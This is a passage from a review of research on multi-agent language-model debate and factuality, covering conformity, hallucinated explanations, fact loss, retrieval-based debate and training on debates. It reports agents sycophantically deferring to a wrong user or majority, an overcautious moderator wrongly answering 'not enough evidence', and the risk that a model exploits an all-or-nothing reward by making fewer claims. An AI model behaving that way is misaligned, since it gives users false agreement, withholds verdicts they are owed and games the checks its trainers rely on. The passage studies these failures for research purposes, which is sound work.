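Kasprova and colleagues then labelled each agent by how often it had agreed with a wrong user in earlier tests. Showing these labels to the other agents raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 points, and by 14 points on a second set of subjects. But the user was wrong on every question, so an agent could have scored 100% by always disagreeing. The labels came with an explanation that some agents tend to accept "the user's incorrect stance", which may have encouraged agents to disagree. Labels assigned at random helped less, so the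 information about each agent probably helped too.

### Why copies of one model confirm a shared error

Reading several answers ought to help because each one is a further piece of evidence. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), show mathematically how this goes wrong when the answers come from similar models. In their account, an agent infers an underlying idea θ from the text it reads and then writes a response *z* that expresses it. If the agent reads a question *x* and responses *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>n</sub>, the probability of its next response is:

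$$P(z \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_n) \propto \sum_\theta P(z \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The product at the end represents the influence of the other agents, since each response that fits an idea multiplies that idea's weight. Suppose an agent on its own favours the true idea over a misconception by three to one, and each wrong answer it reads is twice as likely under the misconception as under the true idea. After two wrong answers, the odds are three to four, so the true idea has a probability of 43%. After five, its probability is 9%.

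Five people who had each looked up the fact separately would deserve that much weight, but five copies of one model that learned the same misconception in training supply only one piece of evidence. As in the martingale result, the formula gives a right answer no more influence than a wrong one.

Estornell and Liu prove that average accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. They also prove that, when the agents are identical, the chance that a round of debate changes the leading idea approaches zero as the group grows. In an experiment, they set some of 11 responses to a randomly chosen answer, and models were more likely to repeat that answer when more of the responses contained it.

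Debate worked better in practice than the theory might suggest. Ordinary debate among six copies of one model beat a single answer in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. Outside arithmetic, the changes ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of six. The experiment did not compare debate with a vote.

Estornell and Liu tried to reduce the repetition by passing on only the answers that differed most from one another or that best fitted the question, and by having a model list and correct misconceptions in each answer. Together, these changes raised TruthfulQA scores by zero to six points over ordinary debate. Favouring different answers can weaken a correct majority, because agents that are right also give similar answers. The proof that this step helps covers only groups in which at least half the agents share the misconception, which a system can't detect in advance.

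Wu, Song and colleagues' remedy for blind conformity has a related difficulty, because it estimates uncertainty from how much the agents agree. After each round, the system measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A trained controller then chooses whose answers each agent reads and how randomly each agent samples its next response. With three agents, an average similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty score of 0.63, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.88. Three agents that repeat the same false birthplace therefore get the same score as three that repeat the true one. The controller is trained with rewards for correct final answers, which may help it recognise some bad patterns of agreement, and the paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens.

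A simpler remedy is to include one agent that argues for the right answer. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, this cut the share of abandoned answers by 54 to 73 percentage points. But copies of a model can't always provide such an agent. If they all make the same mistake, none will argue against it, and tuning makes a useful dissenter harder to find because it leaves their reasoning less varied.

### Agreeing in words without changing an answer

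Polite language can make agents look more easily swayed than they are. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) instructed groups of two or three models to be friendly, neutral or hostile while discussing 50 political and social questions. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6. Depending on the group, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions.

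The models rarely changed their answers. Qian found that each model's first and last choices matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. In two-member discussions, models switched options after only 4% to 5% of turns. In most of these switches, a model met mild disagreement, reported strong agreement with the criticism and then changed its choice.

These were opinion questions with no correct answer, so the result can't show how often debate corrects a false statement. A model that keeps its opinion after an argument may still have learned something. The result shows that an agreeable tone is poor evidence that a model has changed its answer, so the agreeableness that Du and colleagues noticed may have been partly a matter of wording.

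Instructions about agreeableness can have a larger effect when they tell agents to put harmony before accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) set agents to one of eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers. Bertalanič and Fortuna summarise its finding as earlier consensus and lower accuracy than a single agent. Because the prompts create the deference, the experiment shows how deference affects a debate, but not how deferential tuned models are without such prompts.

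The stable answers in Qian's tests are compatible with the large shifts in Kumarappan and Mujoo's. Qian's models gave an answer before the discussion, then faced one or two others that were not set up to argue for the same alternative. Kumarappan and Mujoo showed an 8-billion-parameter model unanimous arguments for a wrong answer before it had given its own. Ordinary debates fall in between, since agents answer first but every other agent may then disagree with them.

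Debate can also lower accuracy even when agents rarely switch answers. If 80% of their initial answers are right and they change 5% of all answers, accuracy falls to 75% if every change is from right to wrong, or rises to 85% if every change is a correction.

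## Do more right answers mean fewer false statements?

Scoring only final answers leaves out most of what a user reads. An explanation can contain ten claims for one answer, and a group of agents could choose the right answer more often while making more false claims to support it. Researchers therefore need to measure the accuracy of answers and claims separately.

### Right choices with false reasons

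*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which an agent answering a multiple-choice question about a pathology image chose the right option, A, but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp and the picture as a view of an operation. A grader who looked only at the letter would have marked the answer correct. The other agents then built on the false description, and the group unanimously chose B, which was wrong.

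In another case, three specialist agents all chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, so at least one explanation had to be wrong, whichever option was right. The agent that combined their answers treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

Zhu and colleagues used an automated auditor to examine 14,400 cases across six medical multi-agent systems. It found unsupported observations in 16.6% of them. In 5.1%, an agent proposed the correct view but the system kept an incorrect majority answer. These rates are approximate, because medical experts who checked a sample covering all ten kinds of failure rejected 48 of the auditor's 200 positive findings.

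Single models have the same problem. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), physicians checked GPT-4V's explanations for 207 image questions. The model answered 81.6% correctly, but 35.5% of its correct answers came with a flawed explanation. It misread the image in 27.2% of the correct cases and made errors of medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions had the same cause. GPT-4V is an old model, so these rates don't apply to current models.

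Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons, although the evidence for this is easy to overinterpret. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compared six models on 150 medical exam questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the lists of concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from wording and from which of several good reasons each one listed.

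Bolla and colleagues also deleted each cited concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed in only 23.3% of cases. This tests whether a reason affects the answer, not whether the reason is true. An answer can also stay the same because other reasons support it, as when a diagnosis is based on four good clues and one is removed.

### One agent against three kinds of group

The clinical study by Jang and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy on the same outputs. It compared a single agent with the panel and layered designs described earlier, and with a three-agent debate that ended with an aggregator, an agent that writes the group's answer. Every agent in a group used the same model. The study tested four models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

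Each combination of system and model handled 200 items from each of three tasks:

- MedExpQA, a set of medical exam questions answered from memory, with explanations written by humans for comparison.
- EHRNoteQA, a set of questions about a patient's discharge notes, which the agents received.
- A detection task, in which agents compared a discharge summary with the hospital record, marked the unsupported passages and gave their reasons.

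A judge model split every explanation into atomic claims and checked each one. For the exam questions, it checked claims against the case, the answer options and the human explanation, then searched 346,691 passages from medical reference works for any claim still unsettled. The agents had no access to those passages. For the other two tasks, the judge looked for claims that contradicted the supplied record or one another. The hallucination rate, roughly the reverse of FActScore, is the average share of flagged claims in an explanation.

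Three kinds of group, four models and three tasks give 36 comparisons with a single agent. The group scored higher in 23. If collaboration made no difference, about 18 would be higher by chance, so this is fairly weak evidence of a general gain. The best group results were also close to a single agent's. DeepSeek's best group answered four more exam questions correctly out of 200, and three more questions about discharge notes. GPT-5.4-mini gained more on the detection task. Its F1 score, which combines finding real errors with avoiding false alarms, rose from 0.415 to 0.497.

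The 95% interval for the change in hallucination rate excluded zero in 12 of the 36 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about two such results. Of these 12 changes, four were decreases, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases, spread over the other three models. The remaining 24 comparisons are too uncertain to show a direction.

The table's claim rates are for a single agent on the exam questions. The last column averages the change in the hallucination rate over all three kinds of group and all three tasks.

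| Model | Contradicted claims | Unverifiable claims | Average change with collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 11.0% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% | 14.7% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% | 15.8% | +1.7 points |

The differences between models are much larger than the effects of collaboration. On every task, models with higher scores tended to have lower hallucination rates, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97. So someone who switches to a better model can usually expect both more right answers and fewer false claims. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek, which scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini on the exam questions but also had more flagged claims.

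That relationship disappeared when the model stayed the same and only the arrangement of agents changed, with correlations ranging from −0.82 to +0.94. Each correlation is based on only four systems, so the individual values mean little, but they give no reason to think that a gain in accuracy from collaboration means fewer false statements.

### Contradicted claims and unverifiable ones

A claim counts as contradicted if a reference refutes it. Jang and colleagues give the example of a statement that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 1 diabetes, when it is the first-line treatment for type 2. A claim counts as fabricated if no reference supports or refutes it, such as a claim that a finding occurs in roughly 12% of similar cases. That percentage might be invented, or it might be correct but missing from the references.

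The number of unverifiable claims therefore depends on the documents used to check them. In a pilot on 336 claims that the human explanations could not settle, the researchers' own collection settled 68%, while the passages supplied with the exam questions settled 42%. A larger collection would presumably have settled more and shown some of the supposed fabrications to be true.

This matters for DeepSeek because the panel lowered its rate of contradicted claims from 5.6% to 4.9% but raised its rate of unverifiable ones from 14.7% to 17.4%, so the combined rate went up. Although the panel made fewer claims known to be false, a doctor might still prefer the single agent's explanation, since an uncheckable statistic can mislead as easily as a wrong one.

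The rise is surprising because the panel's moderator was supposed to discard anything that only one specialist had said. Three copies of one model may have produced the same doubtful details, or the moderator may have added new ones while writing the final explanation. The published rates don't show which of these happened.

For Qwen and Llama, all three kinds of group made both contradicted and unverifiable claims at higher rates than a single agent. GPT-5.4-mini's contradicted claims fell to 3.4% in the layered design, and its unverifiable claims fell to 9.6% in the panel. No arrangement was best at reducing both kinds of error for any model.

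Collaboration had little effect on how often claims contradicted the supplied records, but a larger relative effect on how often claims within an explanation contradicted each other. On the questions about discharge notes, the layered design cut the share of GPT-5.4-mini's claims involved in such internal contradictions from 0.7% to 0.1%, but raised Llama's from 1.5% to 2.9%. Internal contradiction is the least dependable measure in the study, because an explanation that considers a diagnosis and then rejects it can look like it contradicts itself.

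### The model that writes the final answer

Increasing a group from three agents to seven hardly changed the hallucination rate. For the two models tested, the rate rose by an average of 0.5 points on the exam questions and fell by an average of 0.2 points on the questions about discharge notes. Only one of 12 intervals excluded zero.

Replacing one agent had a much larger effect. Jang and colleagues kept the Llama agents' drafts in the layered design but had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer instead of Llama. On the exam questions, contradicted claims fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the seven agents together did no better. GPT-5.4-mini also received the original question with the drafts, and may largely have answered it afresh.

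In the opposite arrangement, Llama wrote the final answer from GPT-5.4-mini's drafts, and only 3.1% of its claims contradicted the record. Llama could evidently pass on good material that it couldn't have produced. The researchers conclude that the rate stays high only when both models are weak, but their detection results don't quite fit. When DeepSeek wrote the final answer, 23.1% of its claims contradicted the record if it worked from Llama's drafts, compared with 10.1% if it worked from Qwen's. Poor drafts appear to have raised DeepSeek's rate even though it is not a weak model.

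To explain why collaboration helped one model and harmed others, the researchers tested how well each model uses criticism. They showed a single agent which claims in its earlier explanation the judge had flagged, along with the type of error, and asked it to answer again. For contradicted exam claims, they also supplied the passage that refuted them.

GPT-5.4-mini's contradicted claims fell from 4.2% to 2.0%, and its unverifiable claims fell by a third. DeepSeek also reduced both. Qwen reduced only contradicted claims, from 9.0% to 7.2%, and Llama showed no clear improvement. The four models rank in the same order by how much they gained from correction as by how well collaboration worked for them. With only four models, chance would produce that match one time in 24.

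The test probably makes correction look somewhat more effective than it is. The researchers re-ran only the items with flagged errors and counted the rest as unchanged. Some flags would have disappeared in any second attempt, and explanations without flags could not get worse. A control group that answered again without feedback would have shown how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Still, Llama also had a second attempt and hardly improved, so a second attempt alone is not enough.

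A debate is harder than this test because the agents have to find the wrong claims themselves before they can correct them.

The study has other limits. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem at length before it answers and may make it better at revising drafts. They ran each combination once, so the intervals reflect the choice of questions but not variation between runs. The judge was also a model. It agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but the annotators gave the same label to only 64% of the exam claims. Changes of one or two points are therefore uncertain evidence about any particular system. The broader finding that accuracy and hallucination can change independently is more secure, because it doesn't depend on any single comparison.

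### True facts that disappear

All of these rates count only the claims in an explanation, so they miss facts that the agents had at the start and later left out. Suppose someone asks whether a woman is wrong to let her boyfriend miss a holiday because his passport has expired. An answer could say that she plans to say nothing and travel alone, but omit that she has already reminded him several times. Every claim in it would be true, but a reader would get the wrong impression.

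That dilemma comes from *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tracked such losses in 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news issues. GPT-5 split each background text into atomic facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent received a position to defend and some of the facts, and wrote a post that mentioned all of those facts. The agents then read one another's posts and revised their own over three rounds.

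After each round, GPT-5 listed the original facts that each post still expressed. If *C* is the set of critical facts and *F*<sub>i</sub> is the set that agent *i* still expresses, the share that survives in the group is:

$$R = \frac{|C \cap (F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \cdots \cup F_n)|}{|C|}$$

This table shows the critical facts that remained after three rounds in groups where all agents read each other's posts. A fact counts as lost only when no agent still mentions it.

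| Model | Ethical disputes | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The largest losses, slightly over 72%, occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news and each could read only some of the others' posts. GPT-4.1 also writes more tersely than the other two models, averaging 87 words when asked to describe news articles briefly, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. The 72% figure is therefore a poor estimate for models in general.

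Discussion itself caused much of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their news posts without reading anyone else's, the group lost 19.2 points of its critical facts, compared with 67.8 points after discussion. An agent that has to respond to several other posts in one paragraph has less room for its own evidence. Facts missing from every post were also hard to recover, because the revision prompt contained the latest posts but not the original list of facts. A system that supplied the source material again in each round might lose much less.

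Telling agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but had little effect on how many facts they kept. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news issues. This is close to the 56% average for groups that each used only one of these models, so mixing them probably helped little.

A good summary also leaves facts out, so Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would significantly mislead a reader. By the third round, GPT-5 judged the facts still present somewhere in the group to be misleading in 64.5% of the ethical disputes and 58.4% of the news issues, up from about a third after the first round. The number of surviving facts was only weakly related to this judgment, so which facts disappear also matters.

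After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of the ethical disputes that a single model had judged correctly with the full background. The lost facts may explain some of these errors, but the agents had also started with partial information and assigned positions, so the test doesn't isolate their effect.

Omissions and false claims require different remedies. A checker can compare a stated claim with a source and remove it if it is false, but catching an omission requires knowing what the answer should have included. Strict filtering, such as the panel's rule against points that only one agent raised, can make omissions worse.

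The two problems can also make each other worse. Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false story based on a news article and told it to oppose the others, which had true but incomplete information. The false story appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 identified all the stories as false when it had the full article.

Copying facts exactly is one way to avoid losing them. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents who must decide whether a delivered product fits an order. One knows which connector the customer ordered and the other knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent alone can only report a 50% chance of a match. The agents can settle the question by telling each other the connector types, but not by exchanging these estimates.

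In 60 tests of this kind, the best method of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, while forwarding the specifications to a final model got all 60 right. But a model can misuse information even when it receives all of it. When Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table with 1,024 entries, it looked up the right value in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right after they allowed it more room to reason.

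### Whether token probabilities expose a poor argument

If a model's token probabilities revealed false or unsupported reasoning, a system could detect weak arguments without a reference library. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debates about how to score student essays. One GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores and cited evidence from the essay. Another, the Auditor, looked for flaws in that argument. The researchers recorded the probability of every token and had GPT-5-mini rate each argument for its reasoning, its use of evidence and how well it followed instructions. GPT-5-mini also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions.

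The detection measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed argument has lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. AUROC was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. The average correlation between confidence and the judge's ratings was 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor.

Token probabilities were therefore useful for detecting severe failures in the Constructor's arguments, but much less useful for the Auditor's. The weaker result for the Auditor matters because debate relies on the critic to catch errors. The correlations with the rating for use of evidence, the one closest to factuality, were only 0.289 and 0.103. These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each rating.

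Unlike an agent recalling a birthplace, an essay scorer has the evidence in its prompt. The paper proposes the same test for mathematics and factual questions but reports no results for either. Many of the false names that models produced in the Tülu 3 experiments had token probabilities above 95%, which is a reason for caution about recall.

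## What changes when agents can look things up or are trained to check?

Copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, and they can't fill those gaps through discussion without an outside source. If the model never learned where a little-known scientist was born, one agent may invent a birthplace and the others will have nothing to check it against.

Agents can also overlap partly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give an upper limit on how often a vote goes wrong, in which *N* agents count for only this many independent ones:

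$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers are correlated. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent agents, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one. Discussion tends to raise the correlation because the agents read increasingly similar text.

Developers can give the agents new evidence or train a model to check better. Training a model to check won't supply a fact it lacks, such as a person's birthplace, but it may help the model use evidence it has but would otherwise overlook.

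### Searching, arguing and searching again

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, gave two debating agents different search tools and had them judge factual claims:

1. Each agent turns the claim into a query. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and each receives the three most relevant documents.
2. Each agent explains whether its documents support the claim, refute it or leave it unsettled.
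3. Each agent reads the other's answer, may change its query in response, then searches and answers again.
4. The debate ends when the agents agree and both answers pass two automatic checks. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge agent decides.

One check requires the retrieved documents to support at least 70% of an answer's statements, and the other requires the answer to address the claim. An answer based on an inaccurate web page can pass both checks.

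The table shows average accuracy on four sets of 200 claims. MAD is Liang and colleagues' "tit for tat" debate, which uses no search. MADKE retrieves documents once, before the debate starts.

| System | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no search | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| One agent with Wikipedia search | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| MAD | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| MADKE | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

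With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD got 24 more claims right than MADKE, out of 800. The lead is much larger with Llama, but MADKE was a weak baseline there because it did slightly worse than Llama alone.

The single agent is an even weaker comparison. It had Wikipedia search but not web search, and it did worse than the same model with no tools. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or incomplete documents. The table doesn't include a single agent that has both tools and can search as often as the pair, so it can't show what the debate itself contributes.

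A further test changed only the tools used in the debate. These averages are calculated from GPT-4o-mini's scores on the four sets.

| Tools of the two agents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Web search and none | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia and none | 61.1% |
| Web search for both | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia for both | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia and web search | 71.0% |

Search raised accuracy by 19 points, almost eight of which came from giving the agents different tools instead of the same one. Two agents that search the same collection can also miss the same facts, because they tend to find the same documents. However, two different tools also return more distinct documents, and one agent that read all of them might have done just as well.

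Searching again in response to an opponent mattered much less. When the agents kept using the original claim as their query, they judged 11 fewer of the 800 claims correctly. Accuracy fell by 2 and 2.5 points on the two Wikipedia-based sets, by 1 point on another and not at all on the fourth.

Tool-MAD also had the highest scores on two medical tests. It scored 77.0% on MedQA, against 74.0% for MADKE and 58.0% for MAD. On PubMedQA it scored only 29.0%, and the others about 22%. PubMedQA questions normally have three possible answers, so all three systems did worse than random guessing. This result is therefore poor evidence that the method carries over to biomedical research.

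### Microsoft's panel of five doctors

A diagnostic system can gather evidence by questioning a patient and ordering tests. Microsoft's MAI-DxO does this with a simulated panel of doctors, and *Science* published a study of it in October 2026. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports 83% accuracy on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. Specialists, who would normally handle such cases, did not take part.

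That comparison can't show what the panel adds, because the underlying model might beat the physicians by itself. According to IT之家, the study's data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel added to it. Yesil (2026) interprets the results the same way in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*.

An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), has the more useful comparison. One model plays all five members of the panel:

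- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and against expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

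The panel starts with a summary of two or three sentences. After each discussion it asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A separate "gatekeeper" model holds the full case report and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. These are the results on 304 cases with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
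| One panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels and a final selection | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One panel solved about ten more cases than o3 alone. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the fall in cost was. Using several panels together solved about 21 more cases than o3 alone, a significant gain, but this compares several attempts with one. A fairer test would run o3 alone several times and select among its diagnoses in the same way.

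Across models from several developers, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with larger gains for weaker models. But the prompt for each model working alone only explained how to ask questions and order tests. It did not tell the model to rank diagnoses, look for contradictory evidence or consider costs. A single agent with those instructions might have gained as much, so the 11 points are the combined effect of the panel and its better instructions.

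Nori and colleagues describe a case that shows how such instructions can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Dr. Hypothesis suggested a toxin from inside the hospital, and the panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, which led the panel to the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

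None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the test can't show how often the panel would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

### A checker that can't see the answer

Even with the right documents, a checker may accept a false statement because it has just read a fluent argument for it. *MARCH*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tries to prevent this by hiding the answer from the checker. One model plays three roles:

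1. The Solver reads a question and some retrieved documents, and writes a response.
2. The Proposer turns the response into short questions and answers, such as "How many patients took part?" and "412".
3. The Checker receives only the questions and the documents, and answers each question for itself several times. Its most common answer counts.

The system then compares the Solver's answers *a* with the Checker's answers *â* and gives a reward for reinforcement learning:

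$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a}_i \text{ for every } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training uses the reward to improve the Solver and the Checker, which share the same weights, and needs no human-written answers. In practice, the comparison mainly covers numbers, which models often miscopy from documents.

The method works for claims that can be checked against the documents. But if both roles misread the same sentence, their answers match and the Solver gets the full reward. The answers can also match when the document is wrong, so MARCH mainly targets faithfulness to the documents rather than factuality.

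Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either biomedical or general questions. FACTS Grounding tests whether a long document fully supports a response. The other columns show average scores on three tests whose questions require linking facts from several documents.

| Roles trained | Biomedical: FACTS | Biomedical: linked facts | General: FACTS | General: linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 19.3% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
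| Solver | 77.1% | 29.2% | 80.1% | 31.6% |
| Solver and Checker | 81.5% | 35.7% | 76.6% | 37.8% |

The untrained model received the same documents, so these gains come from training rather than better evidence. Training only the Solver produced most of the improvement in faithfulness. Training the Checker as well improved the answers to linked questions in both cases, but it raised the FACTS score, which measures faithfulness to the source, in one case and lowered it in the other.

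Some of the gain on linked questions may have been easy to get. When Li and colleagues combined MARCH with a version of the model trained on human feedback, the average rose by only about five points, from 44.7% to 49.6% with biomedical training and from 48.7% to 53.6% with general training.

The paper's main ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, always hide the Solver's response from the Checker. They therefore don't test the central idea, that hiding the response helps. A version whose Checker could read the response might have gained just as much from the same training.

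Another ablation replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a penalty proportional to the share of mismatched claims. The average over seven tests fell from 61.3% to 55.5%. But the all-or-nothing reward favours responses with fewer claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of matching, a response with five claims avoids the penalty 90% of the time and one with 20 claims only 67% of the time. Li and colleagues discuss the risk that a model might exploit the reward, and propose a remedy.

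The reported scores are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues saved the model at regular intervals and chose the version with the best average on the same tests. But that choice can't plausibly explain an increase of 20 points or more on FACTS Grounding.

### Tuning a moderator on debates

Debate-SFT combines the two methods. It is ordinary instruction tuning on examples in which the prompt contains a debate and the response gives a verdict with reasons. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train the moderator of DebateCV, a fact-checking system.

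Two agents argue for and against a claim, using the same evidence. A moderator summarises each round, decides whether to continue and gives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. To create training examples, He and colleagues ran debates about 3,068 claims that human fact-checkers had already judged. The untrained moderator got 936 of them wrong. For each of those, GPT-4o received the correct verdict and wrote a justification based on the debate.

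Their experiment, unlike Tool-MAD's, includes a single agent with the same evidence as the debaters. The table shows accuracy on 500 other claims, with Llama 3.1 8B as the single agent or the moderator. Human fact-checkers collected one set of evidence, and two retrieval systems, HerO and InFact, collected the others.

| System | Human evidence | HerO evidence | InFact evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
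| One agent, untuned | 76.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| Vote of three agents, untuned | 78.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Debate, untuned moderator | 66.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| One agent, tuned | 80.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Debate, tuned moderator | 83.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

Without tuning, adding a debate lowered accuracy by nine to ten points. With GPT-4o as the moderator, an untuned debate scored between 2.8 points below and 1.6 points above a single agent. Even when the agents have good evidence, a debate therefore improves fact-checking only if the model that gives the verdict can judge the arguments.

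After tuning, debate led the single agent by a statistically significant 2.6 to 5.8 points. This is the best evidence here that arguing over fixed evidence can improve a factual verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments, which gave the debate some help from another model, but using Llama for the debaters instead lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The debate also used more computation than the single agent, and voting has often matched debate when both use the same amount of computation. The study by He and colleagues tested voting among untuned agents but not among tuned ones.

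The untuned moderator's main weakness was excessive caution. It wrongly answered "not enough evidence" for 25.0% of the claims that had a different correct verdict, and tuning cut this to 0.4%. Tuning for abstention has the opposite aim. A moderator could avoid all such errors by never giving this verdict, but the higher overall accuracy suggests that Debate-SFT did more than stop the moderator from giving it.

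Tuning helped most on claims that went past the first round of debate, where the untuned moderator was right about 35% of the time and the tuned one about 62%. Tuning on the 936 corrected examples alone gave 70.8% accuracy with the HerO evidence, while tuning on examples the moderator had already judged correctly gave only 63.0%. Most of the useful information therefore came from the human verdicts on cases the moderator had got wrong, not from the agents' arguments.

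The tuned single agent wrongly rejected a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. It cited a 2008 figure of 36% and overlooked a more recent source in its evidence that supported the claim. An opposing debater assigned to defend the claim would have a reason to look for that source.

### Training one model on its own debates

A developer can also use debates to train a model that later answers alone. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had three agents debate problems, then used reinforcement learning to train a single model to give the answers the agents settled on. They also rewarded short answers in the required format. The training uses no answer key, so if the agents agree on a wrong answer, the model learns to repeat it.

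On GSM-Plus, a difficult set of school mathematics problems, six models improved by an average of 8.9 points. They also scored 2.4 points higher than the three-agent debates, although each now gave only one answer. Most also improved on science questions.

The choice of training method made a large difference. This table shows accuracy on GSM-Plus after different kinds of training on the debates:

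| Model | Before | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 42.0% | 47.3% | 51.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.8% | 58.3% | 64.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.6% | 67.9% | 69.9% | 74.7% |

Instruction tuning on debate answers made two of the three models worse. Debate-SFT may have worked better partly because it trained on human verdicts, whereas the debate answers came from the models themselves.

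It is also unclear how much the debate contributed. When Srivastava and colleagues used only the problems that the agents had debated, accuracy was 4.4 points lower on average than with the full set, which included problems on which all three agents agreed from the start. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference. But a simple vote could have supplied the answers to the problems that needed no debate.

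Liu and colleagues instead train a model to take part in debates. They start from the martingale result of Choi and colleagues, in which reading other agents' answers leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. They then let the agent judge what it has read. If this critique adds *m* to the agent's tallies, of which *b* goes to the right answer on average, its expected new belief is:

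$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p + \frac{b - mp}{A + n + m}$$

Debate helps when critiques favour the truth more strongly than the agent already did. For example, the agent that reads five answers and has a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one starts with a belief of 0.60 in the right answer. If its critique adds 2 to the tallies and 1.6 of that goes to the right answer, its belief rises to about 0.62. If only 1.2 goes to the right answer, its belief stays at 0.60, and with 0.8 it falls to about 0.58.

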